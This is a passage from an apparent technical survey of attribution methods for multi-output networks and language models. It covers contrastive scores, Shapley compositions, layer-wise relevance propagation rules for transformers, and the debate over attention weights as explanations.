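Their reason is saturation. In their example, the output is a sigmoid of x1 + x2 and the reference values are 0. The output is 0.5 at the reference and can't exceed 1, so the scores of two positive inputs can't add up to more than 0.5. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, x1 gets the whole total, which is almost exactly 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, and each gets 0.25. The score of x1 has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. The fixed total does under-report x1 here, but because there is a second input,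 not because x1 has a second role.

Logit scores have the opposite problem, because they ignore the competition among classes. Shrikumar and her coauthors therefore subtract an input's mean score over all classes from its score for each class. They justify this by noting that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. An earlier version, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), proves that an input with the same weight in every logit does not affect the softmax, because the same exponential factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels.

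In the two-class network, this adjustment changes both of x1's scores from 2 to 0. With the third class, x1's mean score is 4/3, so its scores become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The scores of x2, originally 1, 0 and 0, become 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, so the two inputs now tie for A.

The plain mean has the weakness of counting every class equally, however improbable. If a model had 1,000 classes and only A and B used x1, the mean would be 0.004 and x1 would keep nearly all of its original score.

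### Is zero the right score?

The best argument for giving x1 a score of zero in the two-class network is that x1's logit scores are partly arbitrary. Subtracting 2x1 from both logits gives A = x2 and B = x3. Every prediction stays the same, but x1's score for A falls from 2 to 0. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that in any network, adding the same function to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without affecting the probabilities or the training loss.

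*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. After the alteration, the logit-based heatmap meant to locate a soccer ball changed radically, while the probability-based heatmap did not change. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training does not push a softmax classifier to relate a shift common to all its logits to anything in the image.

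On the other side, zero is a poor answer to the question of what supports A. Suppose A is "cat", B is "dog" and x1 is the presence of fur. Fur doesn't help to choose between them, but an explanation of "cat" that leaves it out is incomplete, and fur becomes important once "car" is a possible output. The argument is stronger if the outputs don't compete. If the network predicts yes or no for each label with a separate sigmoid, removing x1 lowers both probabilities from 0.95 to 0.73. Adding something to the logits would now change the predictions, so the logit scores are no longer arbitrary. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* also leaves the first side to explain why logit gradients in ordinary trained networks look so meaningful when nothing requires them to be.

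Both sides are right about different questions, which can be separated by looking at differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these differences unchanged, so the scores for a difference are not arbitrary. In a softmax classifier, whether a feature supports A therefore has a definite answer only relative to a named alternative. For A − B, x1 scores 0. The difference between A and the third class is 2x1 + x2, so x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 1. This means x1 supports A against the third class but not against B.

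Experiments on images fit this reading. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated tests of a method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. The method subtracts a weighted average of an input's scores for the other classes, with larger weights for more probable classes. For most gradient-based methods, this amounts to explaining the probability instead of the logit.

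The first test changed pixels slightly in the direction given by each explanation, in nine image classifiers. Following the plain logit gradients raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. This partly follows from the definition of a gradient, since each one points in the direction that increases its own target fastest.

The second test, which is more informative, used a classifier of bird species and images where the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. The runner-up's share of the two leading species' combined probability averaged 0.288. Eriksson and colleagues then kept the regions that a heatmap marked as favoring the runner-up and blurred other regions. The share rose to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps and to 0.759 with contrastive ones. The contrastive heatmaps for the two species were almost complementary, but the ordinary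 ones looked much alike, which suggests that they mostly showed what the two species had in common.

*Contrast-CAT* (2025) found something similar in text classifiers. Comparing a classifier's activations on one text with its activations on others gave better attributions when the other texts came from different classes than when they came from the same class.

### Shapley compositions

A method can also give each input one score for the whole probability distribution. In *Explaining a Probabilistic Prediction on the Simplex with Shapley Compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object to scoring classes one at a time because only the ratios between probabilities carry information. They instead give each input a Shapley composition, which is itself a probability distribution over the classes.

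Adding a composition to a prediction means multiplying the two class by class and rescaling the result to sum to one, as in Bayesian updating. A uniform composition acts as zero because adding it changes nothing. The calculation is otherwise the usual Shapley average over the orders in which inputs can join, with this operation in place of ordinary addition. Adding every input's composition to the average prediction gives the actual prediction. Noé and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies this form of completeness together with linearity and symmetry.

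With the all-zero baseline as the starting point, x1's composition in the small network is (0.5, 0.5) for two classes, which means no contribution. For three classes, it is (0.47, 0.47, 0.06), while x2's is (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). Taking each composition's logarithms and subtracting their mean gives exactly the scores that DeepLIFT's adjustment produced, such as 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3 for x1.

Each composition also has a length, which measures the input's overall influence. The length is 1.63 for x1 and 0.82 for x2, so x1 counts as twice as influential overall, although the two inputs influence A equally. The composition for x1 points directly away from the third class.

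This is consistent with the theorem of Biccari and colleagues, because Shapley compositions amount to ordinary Shapley values for a set of log-ratios, each scored separately. Each log-ratio links classes by comparing one class, or group of classes, with another.

The paper's main example is a classifier that assigns iris flowers to one of three species. For one versicolor flower, the lengths were 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, and 0.36 and 0.28 for the two sepal measurements. Petal length mattered a good deal overall but hardly at all for virginica, since its component toward or away from that species was only 0.01. This would be harder to see in three separate lists of scores. Noé and colleagues present their examples only as proofs of concept. Their estimation procedure assumes that the inputs are independent, and results for more than four classes cannot be plotted in full.

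### Contrasts between words in language models

Much of a language model's computation raises the logits of many tokens (words or word fragments) together. Contrastive attribution therefore explains the difference between two logits. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study why models make mistakes. They applied a form of relevance propagation to the difference between the logits of the first wrong token in an answer and a correct alternative.

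In one case, the prompt was to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma as it should have, though it clearly did in a larger model from the same family.

The scores identified tokens that drove the errors. Masking the highest-scoring tokens stopped the model from producing the wrong output in all 60 cases, and took 1.7 tokens on average. When tokens were ranked by plain gradients instead, masking worked in 96.7 percent of cases and took 3.7 tokens on average. This test compared ways of computing the scores, so it does not show how much the contrast contributed.

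The results also depended little on the choice of alternative. In 12 cases, Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives, and on average about 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

The main limitation is coverage, since only 17 to 41 percent of the failures were usable, depending on the benchmark. On the tests of instruction following and of agents, the most common reason a failure was unusable was that no single replacement token led to a correct answer. Among the usable cases, the heatmap alone showed a likely cause for most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers. People also had to judge what counted as an explanation, and two annotators agreed on only 47 to 71 percent of cases before discussing their criteria.

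Generated text complicates attribution further because each token is an output when the model produces it and an input for the tokens after it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the earlier French words can receive credit for "noir", they get most of it, since they help predict it. If those words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

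On 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens got 29 percent of the attribution and the question got 25 percent. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the question hardly mattered, an error Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Nguyen argues more generally that a score has no definite meaning until the user specifies which quantity it explains, what stays fixed and which inputs can receive credit.

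### Reducing a row to one number

With many outputs, one may want to summarize each input's row in a single number. The table compares some ways of doing this for the three-class network, using leave-one-out effects rounded to three decimals. An effect is positive where the input raises the output.

| | x1, logits | x2, logits | x1, probabilities | x2, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list (A, B, third class) | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.066, 0.066, −0.131 | 0.228, −0.218, −0.011 |
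| Signed sum | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Largest entry by size | 2 | 1 | −0.131 | 0.228 |

On logits, x1 ranks above x2 whichever summary is used, but on probabilities x2 has both the larger absolute sum and the larger single entry. The choice between logits and probabilities therefore matters more here than the choice of summary.

The signed sum is useless for probabilities because it is zero for every input. For softmax logits it is arbitrary, because subtracting 2x1 from all three logits changes x1's sum from 4 to −2 without changing the predictions.

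Explaining the sum of several outputs makes sense when the sum is itself of interest. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this total as the quantity to explain. *DeltaTrace* (2026) likewise gives each prompt token a signed contribution to the score of a whole stretch of text, and the contributions add up to the total change in that score. Even then, a prompt token that makes one word more likely and another less likely can have a total contribution near zero.

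Absolute values prevent such cancellation. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) sums them over all classes to find the feature with the greatest overall impact. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, advise against this because the sum discards direction. A feature that scores 1 and −1 for two classes in one case, and −1 and 1 in another, has an absolute sum of 2 in both, although its effect on each class is reversed.

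They want to measure how similar two cases are. For naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each input separately, they prove that comparing full lists of Shapley values gives exactly the same distance as comparing the evidence. Summing the values over the classes first breaks this equality. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to rank features by overall influence. But the absolute sum doesn't measure breadth either, since ten scores of 1 and a single score of 10 give the same result. For outputs like those in the biomedical experiment, it would also add numbers in different units, such as years of age and log-odds of sex.

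The largest entry shows only an input's strongest role. The largest effect of x1 on the probabilities is to lower that of the third class, so reporting only this entry would leave out x1's support for A and B.

The full list avoids all these losses. SHAP produces this list for a model with several classes, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes. The list is impractical to read for a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens, but a user can still find an input's breadth by counting the outputs where its score exceeds a threshold, provided that the outputs share a unit or each has its own threshold.

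## Layer-wise relevance propagation and inputs with opposing effects

Shapley values and integrated gradients depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network's computation and gives every hidden unit a score. We can therefore see how LRP scores a unit that feeds several later units, including units that push the same output in opposite directions.

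### From one output back to the inputs

LRP uses the value of one chosen output, usually the logit of the predicted class, as the starting relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. All other outputs start with a relevance of zero.

Let z(i,j) be the amount that unit i adds to unit j, which is the value of i times the weight of the connection. The sum of these amounts, plus any constant term, is z(j). Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, apply the epsilon rule to the linear layers of language models. Under this rule, unit i receives from unit j

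R(i←j) = R(j) × z(i,j) / (z(j) + ε·sign(z(j)))

where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. Unit i then adds up what it receives from every unit it feeds. An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

Suppose two hidden units, h and k, both have the value 1 and feed three later units, which feed two outputs:

p = 2h + k, q = h + k, r = 4h

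A = p + q, B = r

Here p is 3, q is 2 and r is 4, so A is 5 and B is 4. If the user starts from A, p gets 3, q gets 2 and r gets nothing. Unit h receives 2 from p and 1 from q, for a total of 3, and unit k receives the remaining 2. Removing h would lower A from 5 to 2, so h's relevance of 3 equals its leave-one-out effect.

So each route to A adds to h's relevance, and h's role in B doesn't affect it. If propagation started from B instead, h would have a relevance of 4 and k would have none.

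Achtibat and colleagues give an example of such a unit in Phi-1.5, a small language model. The model completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and relevance scores identify one neuron in layer 17. That neuron's output weights promote "freezing" most strongly (1.07), followed by "Arctic" (0.76), "skiing" (0.55) and "Rudolph" (0.39). An explanation of "Arctic" leaves out the neuron's effects on the other words, even its stronger effect on "freezing".

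Achtibat and colleagues then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one that relates to sweets. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that relevance can help identify neurons that influence the output, but because they changed both neurons at once, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of removing the first.

### Routes that cancel

Now let an input h reach one output by two opposing routes:

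h = 1, u = 3h, v = 2h, y = u − v

The output y is 1, so the total relevance to distribute is 1. The epsilon rule gives u a relevance of 3 and v a relevance of −2. Unit h is the only input to both, so it receives 3 from u and −2 from v, which sum to a score of 1.

That is the correct leave-one-out effect, since y falls from 1 to 0 without h. But the score is the sum of two effects, one through u and one through v, that are each larger than the total. If another input switched off v, the output would triple. The method combines the two effects when it adds up the relevance arriving at h, so the scores of u and v still show them separately, but a heatmap of the inputs shows only their sum.

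Some versions of LRP also reduce the opposing contributions themselves. The gamma rule gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's total. The parameter γ sets how much extra weight they get, and when γ is infinite, the rule leaves out opposing contributions.

| | u | v | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Gamma rule, γ infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
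| Leave-one-out effect | 3 | −2 | 1 |

All three rules satisfy conservation, but only the epsilon rule matches the leave-one-out effects of u and v.

Even so, the gamma rule can produce better heatmaps, because it dampens the noise that relevance often has in deep image models. Achtibat and colleagues tested one image classifier by replacing parts of the image in order of relevance and measuring how well the order separated important parts from unimportant ones. Switching from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule in an earlier version of LRP raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. They saw no such noise in language models and kept the epsilon rule there.

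Near-perfect cancellation makes the denominator in the epsilon rule very small. If v = 2.99h, y is only 0.01, but u and v still score about 3 and −2.99 because the relevance of y is as small as the denominator. If v = 3h, y is exactly 0 and has no relevance to pass on, so u and v both score 0, although removing u would still change the output by 3. A larger ε makes the scores fall to 0 more gradually as y approaches 0. With y and ε both at 0.01, u scores about 1.5.

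The scores can become very large when a unit near zero receives relevance out of proportion to its value. Suppose u = 3 and v = 2.99, so that w = u − v = 0.01 and y = w + 2 = 2.01. The epsilon rule gives w a relevance of 0.01 and leaves the other 2 with the constant. A stricter rule might assign all the relevance to the inputs, so w would get 2.01. In the next step, u would get 603 and v would get −600.99. These scores still sum to 2.01, but the leave-one-out effects are only 3 and −2.99, so enforcing the fixed total makes the scores useless in this case.

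### Relevance in attention layers

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to pass information between positions in the text. At each position, the model forms a query and compares it with a key from every position it can attend to. A softmax turns the results into attention weights, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors called values. A word can therefore have several roles within one layer, supplying a value and also affecting the weights through its key or query.

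Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, introduced a version of LRP, now known as CP-LRP, that treats the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes to the values and none to the queries, so a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word gets no credit.

CP-LRP also treats the scale in normalization layers as a constant. These layers keep the size of the network's activity steady, so doubling every input to one barely changes its output. Multiplying each input by the output's sensitivity to it therefore gives scores that sum to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance is lost. With the scale held constant, the layer is linear and passes its relevance on.

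Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately on short movie reviews from the SST-2 dataset. They restored words to a blank text in order of relevance and scored each method by how quickly the model became confident in the correct answer. The plain gradient method scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalization scale raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. Almost all the improvement on this dataset came from freezing the normalization scale.

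AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also passes relevance through the attention weights. When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each gets half of the product's relevance. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, which also split it equally.

The softmax needs its own rule. If x(i) is one of its inputs, s(i) the matching output and R(i) the relevance of that output, the input receives

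x(i) × (R(i) − s(i) × ΣR)

where ΣR is the total relevance of all the outputs. This does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a softmax over N zeros still returns 1/N for each, as if it contained a constant. Part of the relevance belongs to that constant. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, add that constants elsewhere in the model also absorb relevance. The scores of the words add up exactly to the logit only if all constants are zero.

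Earlier methods forced relevance to be conserved at the softmax. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on a question about Mount Everest, the scores ran from about −10^15 to 10^15 and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in tests by Achtibat and colleagues. When words in Wikipedia articles were ranked by their importance to predicting the next word, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, and a random ranking about zero. In another test, the language model Mixtral was given questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. The token that AttnLRP scored highest lay within the answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP. This test assumes that the model used only the answer itself, which the researchers acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

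### Comparison with leave-one-out effects

The ranking changes when the standard is the effect of removing one word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports two ways LRP departs from that standard.

The equal-split rule's attributions for a product depend on how the network groups the inputs. For example, x1·x2·x3 equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule assigns 12 to x3 and 12 to x1·x2, which is then split into 6 for x1 and 6 for x2. If the network computes x1·(x2·x3), the rule assigns 12 to x1 and 6 each to x2 and x3.

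| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Multiplying all three inputs in one step gives the same equal split as Shapley values. So with LRP, one input can look twice as important as another because of how the multiplications are grouped.

The same thing happens in a trained network. You et al. built two classifiers of handwritten digits with the same weights and simplified attention without a softmax. The classifiers multiplied the same three matrices in a different order, so they computed the same function. The AttnLRP scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with the leave-one-out effects were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but their correlation with the leave-one-out effects was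 −0.37. A method can therefore give equivalent networks the same scores without those scores matching the effects of removing inputs.

You et al. suggest applying LRP to larger blocks of attention as single units, which would leave fewer arbitrary steps. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead defines rules for elementary operations, so that a limited set can cover many architectures. However, a product rule that splits relevance equally would still depend on the order of multiplication.

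The other departure concerns the softmax. You et al. tested BERT, an older language model, on SST (short movie reviews) and IMDB (longer ones). They masked one token at a time to get the leave-one-out effects, then measured how well these effects correlated with the LRP scores. They also removed parts of the text in order of relevance. The deletion gap in the table, where larger is better, is how much higher the model's output stays when the least relevant parts are removed first than when the most relevant parts are removed first.

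| | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP matched the leave-one-out effects much better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP had a slightly larger deletion gap. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations were almost the same, and CP-LRP had the larger gap.

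Ranking words by their leave-one-out effects gave the smallest gap of the three on both datasets. The deletion test removes many words together, including close substitutes for one another, which helps explain this result. On IMDB, the test also removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out effects came from single tokens. A method can therefore do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

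You et al. blame the softmax rule for much of AttnLRP's error on SST. The rule relies on the output's sensitivity to small changes, but removing a word is a large change. This explanation is plausible, but CP-LRP also differs from AttnLRP in not splitting relevance between attention weights and values, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

Their layer-by-layer results are also mixed. On SST, using CP-LRP only in the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation to 0.55, while using it only in the first six raised the correlation to 0.29. On IMDB, using it in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and using it in the first seven to nine gave the best results, about 0.30.

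The correlations have a further problem, because You et al. scaled each list of scores to sum to one before comparing it with the leave-one-out effects. This scaling leaves the correlation unchanged when the original total is positive, but reverses its sign when the total is negative. Suppose the scores are 2, −3 and 0, and the leave-one-out effects are 3, −2 and 0. Their correlation is 0.97. The scores sum to −1, so scaling turns them into −2, 3 and 0, and the correlation becomes −0.97.

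You et al. do not mention negative totals, so it is unclear whether these affected their results. The effect could be large. If AttnLRP's true average correlation on SST were 0.52, reversed signs in about 29 percent of the reviews would lower it to 0.22, provided the reversals were unrelated to how well the scores matched. Negative totals among the leave-one-out effects would affect both methods alike. Dividing by the sum of absolute values would avoid the problem.

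You et al. list other limits. They studied only a toy example, BERT and one simple attention network, and did not compare every LRP rule. Masking a word may produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. They identify failures but do not offer a tested remedy.

### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so many transformers add a position vector to each word's vector before the first layer. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that the relevance arriving at this sum belongs partly to the word and partly to its position. If an explanation reports only the word's part, its scores no longer add up to the total, which breaks conservation. In three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier that treats patches of an image like words, the positional part was 16.75, 22.39 and 9.22 percent of all relevance.

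Whether existing methods make this mistake depends on what they count as an input. Ali and colleagues checked conservation using the combined vectors, which include both the word and the position, so their total left nothing out. But a combined score can hide opposing effects, as in the two-route example. Suppose the word contributes 3 to one component of the vector and the position contributes −2, so the component's value is 1, and suppose its relevance is also 1. Reporting only the word would then give a score of 3 instead of 1, so leaving out position can make a word look more important as well as less.

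Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues assign half of the rotated query's relevance and half of the rotated key's relevance to the position, then sum these amounts across all layers. They combine the sums with the word's own relevance but keep only the positive contributions. The final heatmap therefore does not show opposing effects and no longer has the fixed total that motivated the method.

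The heatmaps nevertheless did better in most tests. In one test on IMDB reviews with the language model LLaMA 2, adding positional relevance to AttnLRP reduced the error from 7.63 to 6.52, while positional relevance alone gave 6.79. With a smaller model, positional relevance alone gave a lower error (3.92) than the combined method (4.92) or AttnLRP (8.07). In the smallest DeiT model, though, AttnLRP was better at finding the most important patches.

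Positional scores alone do surprisingly well, and the rotary rule may explain part of this. Under this rule, a word with a relevant query or key gets a high positional score even if its place in the sentence makes no difference. Good results for positional scores therefore do not show that the model relied on position.

### Following one concept through the network

Concept relevance propagation separates routes that an ordinary heatmap adds together. The method, described in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), runs LRP from a chosen output back to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one unit or group of units there, sets the rest to zero, and continues back to the input. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image the unit responded to, and the scores add up to the unit's contribution.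 *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies the same filtering to models that outline or locate objects.

In the two-route example, keeping only u gives h a score of 3, and keeping only v gives it −2. These add up to the ordinary score of 1, so the method reveals the opposing contributions that partly cancel in that score. It can also show how one unit contributes to several outputs, if the user repeats the process from each output.

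Achtibat and colleagues did this with an image classifier in which filter 361 responds to thin white strokes. A filter detects the same pattern at every position in an image. Many training photos of safes, whistles and can openers carried a watermark in white letters, and the classifier used this filter to recognize those classes. But the filter also helped it detect a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting the filter to stop the classifier from relying on watermarks could therefore make it worse at recognizing pumas and spiderwebs.

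Another group of filters in a similar classifier responds to buttons and keys. For a photo of a remote control, the filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. Filter 446 was active for the remote control. It had no relevance to that label but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Zero relevance to one output therefore does not mean that a unit is unimportant to the network.

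In a user study with 25 participants per explanation method, participants judged whether a black border around an image had affected a classifier's prediction. With concept relevance propagation, they were right 89.1 percent of the time when the border mattered and 72.6 percent when it didn't. The next best method, Grad-CAM, gave 74.9 and 52.6 percent, and integrated gradients gave results close to guessing. The concept explanations included example images as well as heatmaps, so it is unclear from the study how much the filtering itself helped. Participants also rated these explanations the least clear.

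The method solves the problem when different concepts pass through different units, but not when one unit carries several concepts. Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each filter represents exactly one concept, though they accept that a concept may be spread over several filters.

Suppose h in the two-route example is the sum of two unrelated concepts, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The relevance of a and b is 2.4 and 0.6 if we keep only u, and −1.6 and −0.4 if we keep only v. The ratio is 4 to 1 both times because the epsilon rule divides the relevance that reaches h in proportion to what a and b contributed to h's value. Filtering the later units can therefore change how much relevance reaches h, but not each concept's share of it.

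## Attention weights as explanations

Relevance propagation either holds attention weights constant or passes credit through them. Many people instead read the weights directly as importance scores, because the network has already computed them and they look like percentages. The weights come from a softmax, so the network itself fixes their total at 1.

### How the weights add up

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the exact steps. For position i, an attention layer computes a raw score for each token j from the query q(i) and the key k(j), turns the scores into weights, and averages the values v(j):

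s(i,j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d

w(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,m)), summed over all tokens m

output(i) = Σ w(i,j) × v(j), summed over all tokens j

Here d is the number of entries in a key. A layer contains several heads, each with its own queries, keys, values and softmax.

Each query's attention weights sum to one across all tokens, but the total weight a token receives from all queries has no such constraint. In this example, each of four queries attends to token a and one other token, and the remaining weights are close to zero.

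| | a | b | c | d | e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Query 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Query 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Query 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total received | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Token a receives a total weight of 2.0 across the four queries, out of a possible 4.0. Serving the other three queries does not lower its weight for query 1, so a token can serve many positions without losing weight at any of them.

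Within one query, a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose the text contains another token, f, with the same raw score under query 1 as a and b. The weights of a and b fall from 0.50 to 0.33, although their keys and values haven't changed. Their ratio stays the same because it depends only on the difference between their raw scores. One can therefore compare two tokens under the same query, but a token with a weight of 0.33 in one text is not necessarily less relevant than a token with 0.50 in another.

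In another sense, the lower weight is accurate. The output is an average, and a's value now makes up a third of it instead of half. If someone deletes token j and recomputes the softmax, the output changes by

w(j) / (1 − w(j)) × (output − v(j))

The first factor is 1 for a weight of 0.50 and 0.5 for a weight of 0.33, so a's leave-one-out effect tends to shrink along with its weight. The effect also depends on the token's value, so deleting a token whose value equals the average does not change the output, even if its weight is 0.9.

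The total attention a token receives can also be misleading, because it depends on the token's position. In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If four positions each spread their attention evenly over the positions available to them, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 and the last receives 0.25, an eightfold difference due entirely to position.

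### The dispute of 2019

If attention weights measure importance, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a recurrent network that read each text word by word in both directions, with one attention layer on top.

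Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On seven classification datasets, the average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for attention weights and gradients, and between 0.05 and 0.44 for attention weights and leave-one-out effects. When the recurrent network was replaced with one that processed each word separately, τ with the gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. A likely cause is that a recurrent network mixes the words before attention is applied, so the weight at each position applies to a mixture of words rather than to the word at that position alone.

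Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. For one negative movie review, the model attended heavily to "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find very different weights that changed the output by less than 0.01. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

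This was so easy partly because attention weights sum to one. If all the vectors being averaged were identical, any weights that sum to one would give the same output. A recurrent network makes the vectors more alike by spreading information across positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, so no actual model produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false.

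They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by making all the attention weights equal. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there proves little. On a diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next they trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. On IMDB, this adversary had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. So a real, accurate model can produce different weights.

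Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes every word without its context. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

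The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and almost tied for best on the fourth. This is good evidence that trained attention favors words that are informative about the label, but weaker evidence that the original model relied on those words, because a different network made the predictions in this test. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful, and that their results should make anyone who wants a faithful one cautious.

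Every set of attention weights in the dispute summed to one, so neither side tested whether the fixed total caused the problem. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended gradients, relevance propagation and other methods designed to find the input words that matter most for a prediction.

### What one weight leaves out

A single attention weight can reflect several reasons for attending to a token. Suppose a token matches a query for two reasons that each add 2 to its raw score, and the only other token scores 0. The first token's weight is 0.98. With only one of the reasons it would be 0.88, and with neither it would be 0.50. The second reason therefore adds only 0.10 to the weight when the first is present, but would add 0.38 by itself. As a result, a token relevant for two reasons can look hardly more important than a token relevant for one. The weight also hides opposing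 reasons, since contributions of 6 and −2 to the raw score produce the same weight as contributions of 4 and 0.

This crowding happens only within a head. If different heads attend to the token for the two reasons, it can have a weight near 1 in both. Averaging the weights across heads, as many visualizations do, discards these separate values. In a layer with eight heads, a token with a weight of 1 in one head and 0 in the others has an average weight of 0.125.

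An attention weight also doesn't measure the size of the value vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the weighted vector that each token adds to a head's output. They did this for all 144 heads of BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In the head with the most variation, the vectors before weighting ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal weights could add vectors that differed thirteenfold in length.

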